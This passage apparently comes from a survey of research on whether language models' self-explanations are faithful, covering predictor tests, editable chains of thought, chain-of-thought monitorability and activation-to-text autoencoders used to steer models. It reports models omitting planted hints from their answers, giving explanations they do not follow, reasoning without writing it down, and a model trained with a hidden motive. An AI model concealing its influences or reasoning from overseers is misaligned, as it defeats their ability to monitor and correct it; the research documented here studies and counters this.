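Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test is demanding. Results were somewhat better on a more lenient version. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to edit film reviews and e-SNLI pairs just enough to flip their own answers. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, whereas the 2025 study found no clear link with general ability. The two studies measured different things, because nobody can list every possible edit to free text.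 Kalyvas and colleagues could therefore check that an edit was small but not that it was the smallest. Swapping "terrible" for "wonderful" in a review is also easier than finding a threshold in square feet.

When the models were asked to name the key evidence before editing it, their edits became smaller and more closely matched the evidence that people had marked, but they flipped the answer less often. Asking for a rationale made the explanations more plausible but less faithful.

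### Helping a reader predict the next answer

Some of the same researchers reached a more favourable result a year later with a different test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's self-explanation helps someone else predict its behaviour. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions about topics such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas.

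The model under test answers a question about one patient and explains its answer. A second language model, the predictor, then predicts how the first model will answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. In most of the datasets, the similar patient is a real record that differs from the first in at most two features, which avoids absurd or irrelevant cases. The researchers used 7,000 such pairs and averaged the results over five predictors.

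The explanations helped for every model, raising the predictors' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The researchers also calculated how much of the *possible* improvement the explanations delivered:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, they remove 6 of its 20 points of error, a normalized gain of 30 percent. The 18 models' normalized gains ranged from 11 to 36.5 percent, so even the best explanations left nearly two thirds of the errors in place.

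Some bad cases also don't show up in the averages. For the larger models, 6 to 9 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and hit the men. A reader would naturally have applied the stated principle to the second case, but the model did not follow it there.

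To test whether a model has any advantage in explaining itself, the researchers also replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Predictions became slightly worse, with the normalized gain falling from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 percent for Google's Gemma 3 models. Self-explanations seem to contain something that another model cannot supply. But roughly nine tenths of their value came from information that any competent model could have provided from the question and the answer, as the Frogger generator did from the board and the move.

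### Why both results can hold

Finding the smallest change that flips an answer requires more self-knowledge than helping a predictor, because the model has to locate its own threshold exactly. For the latter, it often needs only to mention which features counted and in which direction. An explanation that the patient's age raised the risk would help a reader guess the answer for an older patient, even if neither the model nor the reader could identify the age at which the answer flips. The 2026 study also grouped ages and similar figures into broad bands, so precise thresholds mattered less.

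In the loan example, the sentence "your income is too low, although your clean record counts in your favour" would support Rule A over Rule B. It would help predict the outcome for an applicant with 35 thousand and no missed payments, but would not reveal that the threshold is 30 thousand. A model that gives such explanations could do well on the 2026 test and still fail the 2025 test. Self-explanations can give users some help in learning which factors generally affect a model's decisions, but an applicant who wants to know how much more she must earn would do better to have someone run what-if queries.

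The kind of explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small open models answer a question about a passage, then had GPT-5-mini predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. They compared rationales with attribution explanations, which are made by altering parts of the passage to find which ones most influence the answer. The table gives the improvement in percentage points over predictions made without an explanation.

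| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word, quoted in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution result, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

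Rationales written after the answer helped little. Quoting one influential sentence helped several times as much, but most of that benefit disappeared when a language model rewrote the attribution result more smoothly. Reasoning written before the answer helped most, though much of what it conveyed was about the passage rather than the model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by 18 on average.

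Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that tests of this kind can establish faithfulness at all, because a language model may give different answers to the same question on different runs, and a missing comma can change its output. A failed prediction may therefore reflect noise rather than a bad explanation. The 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues partly answers this objection. They ran two of the models repeatedly to estimate the best score that any predictor could reach. For Qwen3-32B, that estimate was 78 percent and the actual score was 36 percent, so noise explains some, but less than half, of the shortfall.

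Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people evaluate self-explanations as arguments, not as reports of how the model reached its answer. A doctor could weigh a model's case for and against a diagnosis regardless of how the model produced it. This makes sense when the reader is competent to make the decision alone, but it does not help an auditor who wants to know whether the model relied on a patient's sex. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

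### Training models to report what influenced them

If ordinary training does not reward faithful explanations, developers could add a reward for them. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The model chooses "to be helpful" over "to take credit". If adding one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, flips the answer to "to take credit", that word must have caused the flip, because nothing else changed. A faithful explanation should therefore mention it.

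During training, the model receives a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise. A fixed answer key could not replace this procedure, because a word that changes one model's answer may have no effect on another model, or on the same model later in training.

The researchers calculated the correlation, across a whole dataset, between how much an inserted word influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A score of 1 means the explanations mention exactly the words that mattered. A model that mentions every inserted word, or none, scores zero. Two 8-billion-parameter models scored near zero before training and up to 0.66 afterward, and up to 0.69 on kinds of question they had not trained on.

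The researchers first tried a simpler method, training the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The models became good at this, but their explanations still left out the influential words. Mentioning those words in explanations therefore required separate training.

The improvement was also narrow. Training on inserted random words carried over only weakly, and in just one of the two models, to inserted phrases that signal the user's bias. Training on those phrases did not carry over to random words in either model. Cheah and colleagues cannot yet explain the difference.

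Even if this training succeeded completely, the user would have limited power, because the model is rewarded for mentioning the word "secretly", not for ceasing to rely on it. If a lender's model trained this way mentioned that an applicant's postcode had lowered her score, she would know what to object to, but the postcode would still count against her.

### Conversations with tools

A single explanation rarely answers every question, so some systems let users ask more. TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and colleagues presented in 2022, answers questions in plain language about models that work with tables of data. *INTERROLANG*, by Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, adapts it to models that classify text. Users can explore three such models: one that labels tweets as offensive or not, one that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, and one that sorts remarks in a dialogue into types such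 as questions and requests.

InterroLang translates the user's question into a command, runs it, and inserts the result into a reply. The best version produced the correct command for about 79 to 84 percent of the questions that real users had typed. Replies look alike in the chat window even though they come from very different sources.

| What the user asks | How InterroLang gets the answer | Source |
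|---|---|---|
| What is the label for this sentence of mine? | It runs the classifier on the new sentence | Operation on the model |
| Which words mattered most? | It calculates each word's influence from the classifier's internal values | Operation on the model |
| What small change would cause a mistake? | It runs an automated attack on the classifier | Operation on the model |
| How often is the model wrong? | It compares the classifier's labels with the correct ones | Operation on the model |
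| What edit would flip the label? | A separate language model proposes altered texts | Generated text, which needs checking on the classifier |
| Which training examples are similar? | A separate program compares the meaning of sentences | Search of the data |
| Why is this text offensive? | A separate language model writes a reason from the text and the label | Generated text |

The last reply is what most people would call an explanation, but it has the weakest connection to the classifier. Like the Frogger generator, the language model that writes it receives only the input and the output. The similar examples also reflect the separate program's measure of similarity, not the classifier's.

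Nevertheless, the ten students who tried the system rated the rationales highest, on average, of all the explanations. In a second study, six people, four of whom had co-written the paper, guessed the classifier's label from the text and a series of explanations. They were right 95 percent of the time in cases that included a rationale, compared with 85 percent for proposed edits and 88 percent for similar examples. This is weak evidence that the rationales convey how the classifier works, because people guessed the label of the *same* text that the rationale explained, and a sentence about "multiple instances of insults" almost reveals the label. The tests by Mayne and by Hong and Roth avoid this problem by using a different input from the one explained.

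The system's strength is that users can check one kind of answer against another. Feldhus and colleagues suggest forming a hypothesis from a rationale or a list of important words, then testing it with altered texts. If the rationale is that the text contains an insult, the user can delete the insult and rerun the classifier. This is a true what-if query, and its result does not depend on anyone's writing skill.

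Users cannot change the classifier through InterroLang, which has no command for correcting it and does not let them add their altered texts to the dataset. Feldhus and colleagues list an automatic feedback loop among the missing features. They collected more than 1,400 conversation turns with users' ratings, which developers could later use for training, but the users who gave the ratings see no effect from them.

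In an ordinary chat with a large language model, an objection can have more effect, because it becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next reply. Someone who pointed out to GPT-5.2 that it had treated men and women differently might well get a different decision for the rest of that conversation. The objection would not change the model's weights, which are the parameters set during training. Another user with the same dilemma would start without the objection, and so would the first user in a new chat, unless the product had saved it and added it to the input.

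## Reasoning models whose chain of thought users can edit

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, which can run to more than a hundred steps, before it answers. Like a user's objection in a chat, the chain becomes part of the text from which the model continues, so someone who can change a line of it may be able to change the answer. A rationale added after the answer cannot affect that answer.

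### Why the written steps can matter

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, the computation for each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the model can take in sequence without writing anything down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that any long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought at some point. The chain then works as a memory where the model writes intermediate results that later tokens can use.

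The argument applies only to problems too long for the model to solve internally. On an easier problem, the model may reach the answer without a chain of thought and write one anyway. A reasoning model can also ignore what the chain adds because it still has the question in its input, unlike the second network in Camburu et al.'s explain-then-predict design, which received only the explanation.

### One corrected step, two outcomes

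Suppose a user asks how many people can sit in a hall with 14 rows of 12 seats if 9 seats are broken. The model writes:

1. 14 × 12 = 158.
2. 158 − 9 = 149.
3. The hall can seat 149 people.

The first step is wrong, because 14 × 12 is 168. The user corrects it, deletes the two lines below it and lets the model continue.

The model may now use the correction, writing "168 − 9 = 159" and answering 159. Or it may write "Let me check: 14 × 12 = 158" and arrive at 149 again. In that case, it has recalculated the product from the original question, which is in its input alongside the correction, and repeated its error. If the user had left the old second and third lines in place, the model could also have copied 149 from them.

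An answer of 159 does not prove that the edit worked, because the model might have multiplied correctly on a second try without it. A deliberately wrong edit is a better test. If the user changes the first step to 178 and the model answers 169, the number must have come from the edited text. If the model still answers 159, the answer is correct, but the written steps had less influence on it. Users want a model to accept good corrections and reject bad ones, but it can reject a bad one only by relying on something other than the edited line.

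### Early tests: shortened chains and planted errors

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran tests of this kind on a model with 175 billion parameters. In one algebra question, 30 percent of a fictional population own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2 percent from a list of five answers. The researchers then replaced one sentence of the chain with a version that had 20 percent instead of 24. The model continued from the error, calculated 6 percent, which was not on the list, and chose 4.67 percent.

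In a second test, the researchers cut the chain off after each sentence and asked the model for an immediate answer. If the answer was the same as with the full chain, the remaining sentences had probably not influenced it. The last two columns of the table show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the points at which the researchers cut the chain or inserted an error.

| Task | Correct without chain | Correct with chain | Changed by cutting | Changed by an error |
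|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model hardly needed its chain of thought on easy science questions, so editing it would have had almost no effect. On algebra, the chain often determined the answer. On logic questions, it influenced many answers without making them noticeably more accurate. On most tasks, larger and more capable models depended less on their chains than smaller ones did.

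The format of the reasoning also made a difference. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that corrupted steps changed the final answer more often when a question was split into sub-questions and each was answered separately than with ordinary chains. A corrupted step's effect may also depend on its position in the chain. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps at different points and uses the term "reasoning horizon" for the point where they influence the answer most.

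### Planted hints

A planted error can show that a written step affects the answer, but it cannot reveal an influence missing from the chain. Researchers look for such influences by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint affects the model's answer, a faithful chain should include it.

*Lie to Me* (2026) ran this test on reasoning models from several developers and compared their chains of thought with their final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93 percent of its chains and in none of its answers. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale were 98 percent of chains and 5 percent of answers, and for Step-3.5-Flash they were 98 and 3 percent.

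The percentages depend heavily on the grader. A language model acting as judge rated about 70 percent of all cases faithful, while an automatic pipeline that combined text patterns with other models rated about 83 percent. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the two ratings differed by 43 percentage points. Across all the model families, chains of thought were less likely to acknowledge hints that exert social pressure than hints that involve breaking a rule.

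If the chain mentions the hint and the user deletes that sentence, the hint is still in the question, so the model may choose B again and give a different argument for it. To test properly whether the hint influenced the answer, the user could remove it from the question and run the model again, which is a what-if query. If the chain never mentioned the hint, the user would have nothing to delete and might not suspect an influence.

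### Models that need the chain less

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how much the chain of thought reveals about the model's behaviour. Astra writes shorter chains than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. Comparing chains of similar length removes most, but not all, of the gap between the two models. In one set of health questions, information that the testers had added changed Astra's answers, but the chain gave a reason that seemed independent of it. Astra's final answers in the same test acknowledged the added information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so the chain does not always reveal more than the answer.

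Astra can also solve many more problems without a chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from the same month, describes tests in which the model had to answer immediately.

| Task, answered without a chain | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| Grade-school word problems | 84% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

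The post estimates that without a chain of thought, Astra has an even chance of solving problems that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes. The new estimate is rough because Astra did so well on the existing tests that the researchers had to add imaginary longer ones and assume it would fail them.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that replacing a model's chain of thought with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, which suggested that the model was not using the extra text for unwritten reasoning. But when testers later appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to competition problems, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no information about the problems, so the model must have used the additional computation for reasoning it did not write down.

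A model like this can answer the hall question without written steps. A user who changed 168 to 178 might still get 159, and a user who corrected a real mistake could not tell whether the correction had helped. Edits are more likely to matter on problems the model cannot solve without written steps. The evidence is somewhat better for these problems, since OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

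Other developers report a smaller change. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind considers its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models but still finds its chains of thought legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal audits, though less of it in more powerful models. Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and the published tests differ too much to compare directly.

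### Finding the step to change

Users have to read a chain of thought before they can correct it, but 11 of the 16 regular chatbot users recruited for *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) rarely or never looked at a model's reasoning. The researchers built Hippo, which turns the chain of the open model DeepSeek-R1 into a tree of topics whose parts users can add, edit, delete or regenerate. A second model, GPT-4o, marks places where the chain needs information about the user, such as a holiday budget, and Hippo pauses there so the user can supply it. Hippo then puts the edited text back between the markers that enclose DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 writes its answer from there.

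Each participant considered one everyday dilemma with Hippo and another with a plain-text chain that they could also edit. One dilemma was whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who resist help. Participants rated their control over the reasoning at 5.75 out of 7 with Hippo and 4.19 with plain text. They also felt more aware of the chain's assumptions with Hippo (6.25 against 4.69). Since both versions allowed editing, the difference came from the presentation and the prompts for input. One participant said of the plain text, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start". Even with Hippo, participants seldom changed anything unless the system asked them to.

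The study offers much weaker evidence about the answers. Participants were not significantly more satisfied with them, and Pang and colleagues did not systematically analyse how the model responded to edits. When one participant told Hippo that a friend tended to "gaslight", the answer included advice about this, but an ordinary chat message with the same information might have worked as well. Hippo also highlights the parts of the tree that match each sentence of the answer. GPT-4o finds these matches by comparing meanings, so a highlighted step may not have influenced the sentence, and a user could waste an edit on it.

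With Hippo, users have to notice mistakes themselves. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, which searches for mistakes automatically but does not let users edit the chain. It draws lines from each step to the later steps that depend on it and marks suspected errors in red. In one example, a chain dates the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope to 1992 instead of 1990 and then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction is correct but uses the wrong date, and the user can follow the lines back to the step that needs fixing.

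ReasonDiag checks facts through web searches. To check logic, it uses a language model to translate the steps into formulas and a separate program to test whether each conclusion follows. On 13 chains that people had labelled sentence by sentence, the system found on average 80 percent of the errors, but only 31 percent of its flags were correct. GPT-5, when asked directly, found 66 percent of the errors, and 43 percent of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues chose to accept false alarms because a missed error forces the user to search the whole chain. That choice suits a tool for inspection, but false alarms would be riskier in a tool for editing, because users might change steps that were right.

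Sixteen participants tried ReasonDiag on two chains and rated its help in locating wrong steps at 6.25 out of 7. These ratings are opinions, and the study does not report how often participants identified the right step. In a chain about baseball statistics, one participant found that the model had first qualified a figure with "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established, without any new evidence. A user who wanted to fix that chain would have to change the first mention. The lines that helped him find the problem have the same limitation as Hippo's highlights, because a language model infers them from the text. They trace the written argument, not the computation inside the model. Several participants wanted to correct the errors as well as see them.

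### From a corrected step to a corrected answer

Vis-CoT, by Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues (2025), lets users edit a model's chain of thought in three ways. They can flag a step as wrong, which keeps it on screen but leaves it out of the model's next input. They can prune a step, which removes it and everything that follows from it. They can also graft a new step onto a valid one, and the model continues from there.

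In one test problem, a farmer with 15 cows and 23 chickens sells 6 cows and buys 8 chickens, and the model must work out how many legs are now on the farm. The model correctly calculated 36 cow legs and 62 chicken legs, for a total of 98, but then added two for the farmer and answered 100. In less than 15 seconds, a user pruned the step about the farmer, and the chain ended at 98. The model contributed nothing after the edit, since the user had recognized the right answer in the chain and removed what came after it.

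In a study with 24 participants, the researchers compared Vis-CoT with chains that users could read and regenerate but not edit. Accuracy rose from 75 to 92 percent on grade-school mathematics, from 80 to 94 percent on multi-step yes-or-no questions, and from 68 to 92 percent on planning tasks. Users made about two changes per task. These gains reflect the participants' ability as well as the model's, and many participants could presumably have solved a grade-school problem alone. The model, Llama-2-70B, was far weaker than current ones, which make fewer mistakes that a layperson can spot. Another reason to treat the paper's details with some caution is that its reference list gives the wrong co-authors for the study by Lanham and colleagues.

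Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, worked with harder questions and ran into the second outcome of the hall example. When they gave a model its corrected chain, it often completed the rest with the same wrong steps as before. Their system therefore rewrites the edited chain before the model sees it:

- Before the edit, it drops filler phrases and masks the numbers, so that the model is less likely to repeat its old text.
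- It puts the user's edit in bold.
- After the edit, it removes everything except section headings, because later steps may depend on the error.

A second language model can then condense the corrected chain of thought. The system sends it to the first model with the original question in a new session, so the first model starts again with the corrected chain as guidance instead of continuing its old one.

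The main test used 20,000 difficult questions in four subjects. The table shows how often the model got the targeted step right after a correction by chat message and after a correction by edit.

| Subject | Chat message | Edited chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55% | 72% |
| Physics | 50% | 67% |
| Chemistry | 49% | 71% |
| Biology | 45% | 63% |

Zhou and colleagues report a relative improvement of over 25 percent, while the differences in the table are 17 to 23 percentage points. In every subject, the model failed to carry out more than a quarter of the corrections even with editing. The effect on whole solutions was smaller. The model solved 54 percent of the questions unaided, 65 percent after one correction by chat and 75 percent after one edit. After four rounds, it solved 80 percent with chat and 87 percent with editing.

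Deep Interaction also used about 40 percent fewer tokens than the chat version, partly because the chat version resent the full conversation with every correction, while Deep Interaction started afresh. Its elaborate rewriting may not be essential. In a smaller comparison, Hippo's method reached 96.1 percent accuracy after five rounds, against 96.8 percent for Deep Interaction.

In the large test, a program with access to the correct solutions made the edits instead of people. To check this substitute, the researchers also gave students 200 of the hardest problems. After four rounds, the students had guided the model to 172 correct solutions, and the program had guided it to 150. This supports using the program, but the students came from leading universities and were working on exam problems. Zhou and colleagues warn that the model may follow a user's wrong correction and invent a justification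 for it. They think the method suits people who know the subject well enough to recognize a faulty step.

### What an edit leaves unchanged

In all of these systems, an edit is a one-off change, like an objection in a chat. The next person who asks about 14 rows of 12 seats may get 149 again unless another part of the system stores the correction and supplies it later.

Most people who use commercial models cannot make even this limited change, because they never see the chain. Chen and colleagues compared seven providers in March 2026. The apps from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI displayed summaries, while those from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral displayed the chain itself. The provider produces a summary from the chain, often leaving out steps. The model does not continue from the summary, so editing it has no more effect on the answer than editing a rationale. A user can still send the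 corrected reasoning as a new message, but the summary may have omitted the step that went wrong.

Davies and Bearman note that providers have reasons to withhold the chain of thought, since competitors could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They therefore recommend access only for governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders, for monitoring rather than editing. Outside evaluators' current access varies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received raw chains from several developers for a risk assessment in early 2026. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, could see that model's chains for two days but had no access to those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

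Users who can see the raw chain may still be unable to edit it well, since some models' chains have drifted away from ordinary English. When OpenAI published excerpts from the chains of agents that had misbehaved, it added "plain-language interpretations" beside the originals. A user who needs a translation to read a step would struggle to rewrite it with confidence. Open models such as DeepSeek-R1 are best suited to editing because their chains are visible and whoever runs them can decide what text goes between the reasoning markers.

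## Text descriptions of a model's internal state that can be edited

Editing a chain of thought changes only what the model has written down, and a capable model may not need that text. The model computes with activations, long lists of numbers that represent its internal state at one point. People cannot read or correct these lists. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a way to turn an activation into English text and the text back into an activation, so editing the text can change what the model does next.

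### From numbers to words and back

The method uses three copies of the same language model. The target model stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Together, the verbalizer and reconstructor form an autoencoder, a system that learns to reproduce its input after converting it to a more restricted form, in this case English.

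Training repeats four steps:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record an activation from a layer about two-thirds of the way through it.
2. The verbalizer describes the activation.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from the description.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to a close match, and the reconstructor's parameters shift to bring its next attempt closer.

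The researchers report the quality of the match as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructed activations give an error of 3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

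Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, and in some early runs its text became garbled even as the FVE rose. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these guesses, which brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the style of the guesses.

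This objective ties the text to the model more closely than imitating human reasons does. Unlike the Frogger generator, the verbalizer works from an activation inside the target model, and its reward depends on whether that activation can be recovered from the description. If the model were in a different state after reading the same text, the same description would score worse. However, the description covers only one layer at one moment, not the rule the model uses to decide, and the objective doesn't require the description to be true.

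The descriptions have helped developers find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model wrote any of it, often before the message contained any plausible cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English alongside answers left in the original language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, also describes a test in which an AI auditor looked for the hidden motive of a model trained to have one. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 percent without them.

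### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether edits to a description affect the model by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before it had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers then did the following:

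1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They ran the original and the edited description through the reconstructor, which gave two activations.
3. They subtracted the first activation from the second. The difference, Δ, represents the edit.
4. They added Δ to the model's state at the line break and let the model continue.

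In symbols, the last step is:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

Here *h* is the model's state, the double bars denote the length of a vector (a list of numbers), and α sets the strength of the addition. At α = 0.5, the addition is half as long as the state. One edited continuation read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

Adding only the difference keeps the rest of the state, including whatever the description left out. When the researchers instead replaced the whole state with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. But replacement worked consistently on the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

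Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the edit succeeded roughly 50 percent of the time. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, but some of the lines made little sense (one ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). The edit therefore removed the old plan more reliably than it produced a coherent new one.

The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the edit might have made that word more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized, the model gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit did not mention any specific odd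 number. The result depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the edited state influences which number the model chooses but question whether it is a belief about rewards. The model may respond to the added numbers as it would to a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. The edit would have the same effect if the state were a representation of the instructions or only a tendency towards certain outputs.

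This dispute matters less to a user who only wants to change the output. The reconstructor translates the edited description into the numbers the model calculates with, so the edit feeds into a later computation, unlike the loan applicant's rewritten sentence. But the edit affects only one position in one text and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model will plan for "rabbit" again the next time it processes the carrot line.

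### Editing how a model reasons

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), short for "verbalize, edit, reconstruct, steer", applies the same idea to how a model reasons. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Let me verify" to check work that was already right, which lengthens their chains of thought. VERS uses an autoencoder trained on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open reasoning model. The last paragraph of each description predicts what the model will write next, and Vitenko replaced it with one of two fixed texts. The "doubt" edit predicts a sentence such as "Wait, let me double-check that." The "continue" edit predicts the next step of the solution.

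Vitenko tried single low-strength edits at 200 paragraph breaks where the model had originally carried on and at 200 where it had written "Wait". The table shows how often the next paragraph then started with doubt.

| Paragraph break | Nothing added | Random numbers of the same overall size | Continue edit | Doubt edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model had carried on | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |
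| Where it had written "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |

Each edit pushed the model in the direction its text described, while random numbers did not have this effect. The effects were partial. After a "continue" edit, the model still doubted itself in about three of four cases where it had done so before.

To steer whole solutions, Vitenko made continue edits at 35 points in a single chain of thought and averaged the differences into one fixed direction. VERS adds this direction at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, on any question, without running the verbalizer or the reconstructor again. For the larger models, Vitenko converted the small model's direction with a fitted map and tuned the direction's strength. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH-500 contains harder problems, and the competition problems come from contests such as the American Invitational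 Mathematics Examination.

| Questions | Model size (parameters) | Accuracy without VERS | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.7 billion | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.82 |
| MATH-500 | 1.7 billion | 91.2% | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| Competition | 1.7 billion | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| Competition | 8 billion | 72.7% | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| Competition | 30 billion | 76.6% | 11.6% | −5.4 |
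| Competition | 235 billion | 83.4% | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The losses on hard problems may occur because the direction suppresses useful checks along with useless ones. The chain Vitenko used to build the direction contains a useful check, which showed that the model had calculated an area of 624 when the problem gave 288. In a separate sample of 1,000 solutions, 1.8 percent of the passages of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 41 percent left a right answer unchanged. A simple classifier could partly predict from the activation whether a useful check was coming, but pausing the steering at those points preserved no more accuracy than pausing it at random.

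A much simpler method comes close on easy questions. Telling the model to "Solve concisely" and avoid repetition cut token use by 34.9 percent on GSM8K with no clear loss of accuracy. Anyone who can write instructions for a model can do this without editing its internal state.

Unlike the rhyme edit, the fixed direction affects answers to other questions, for as long as someone keeps adding it. Vitenko also made the change permanent by further training Qwen3-8B on correct solutions it had written under VERS. The model then used 33 percent fewer tokens on new questions without any steering, but lost 0.85 points. This step works like the retraining methods described earlier, and the correction originally came from an edited description.

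Averaging *doubt* edits at the same 35 points produced a direction that did not reliably increase doubt, whereas reversing the continue direction did, which weakens the connection between the edited words and their effect. Vitenko also never tested whether the verbalizer's descriptions were needed. The reconstructor might have produced a similar direction from two handwritten texts, one about checking and one about continuing. If so, VERS would still be a way to control the model with words, but it would not depend on an explanation of the model's state.

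### How much of a description is true

The descriptions often contain invented details. In the rhyme experiment, the description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which did not appear in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were usually related to the text, and that claims about its general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

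Reconstruction is also much worse on some kinds of text. The autoencoder in VERS reached an FVE of 0.63 on web pages and chats but only 0.30 on reasoning, the kind of text Vitenko wanted to steer. In one case, the description correctly indicated that the model had just found a contradiction, but it quoted a sentence the model had not written.

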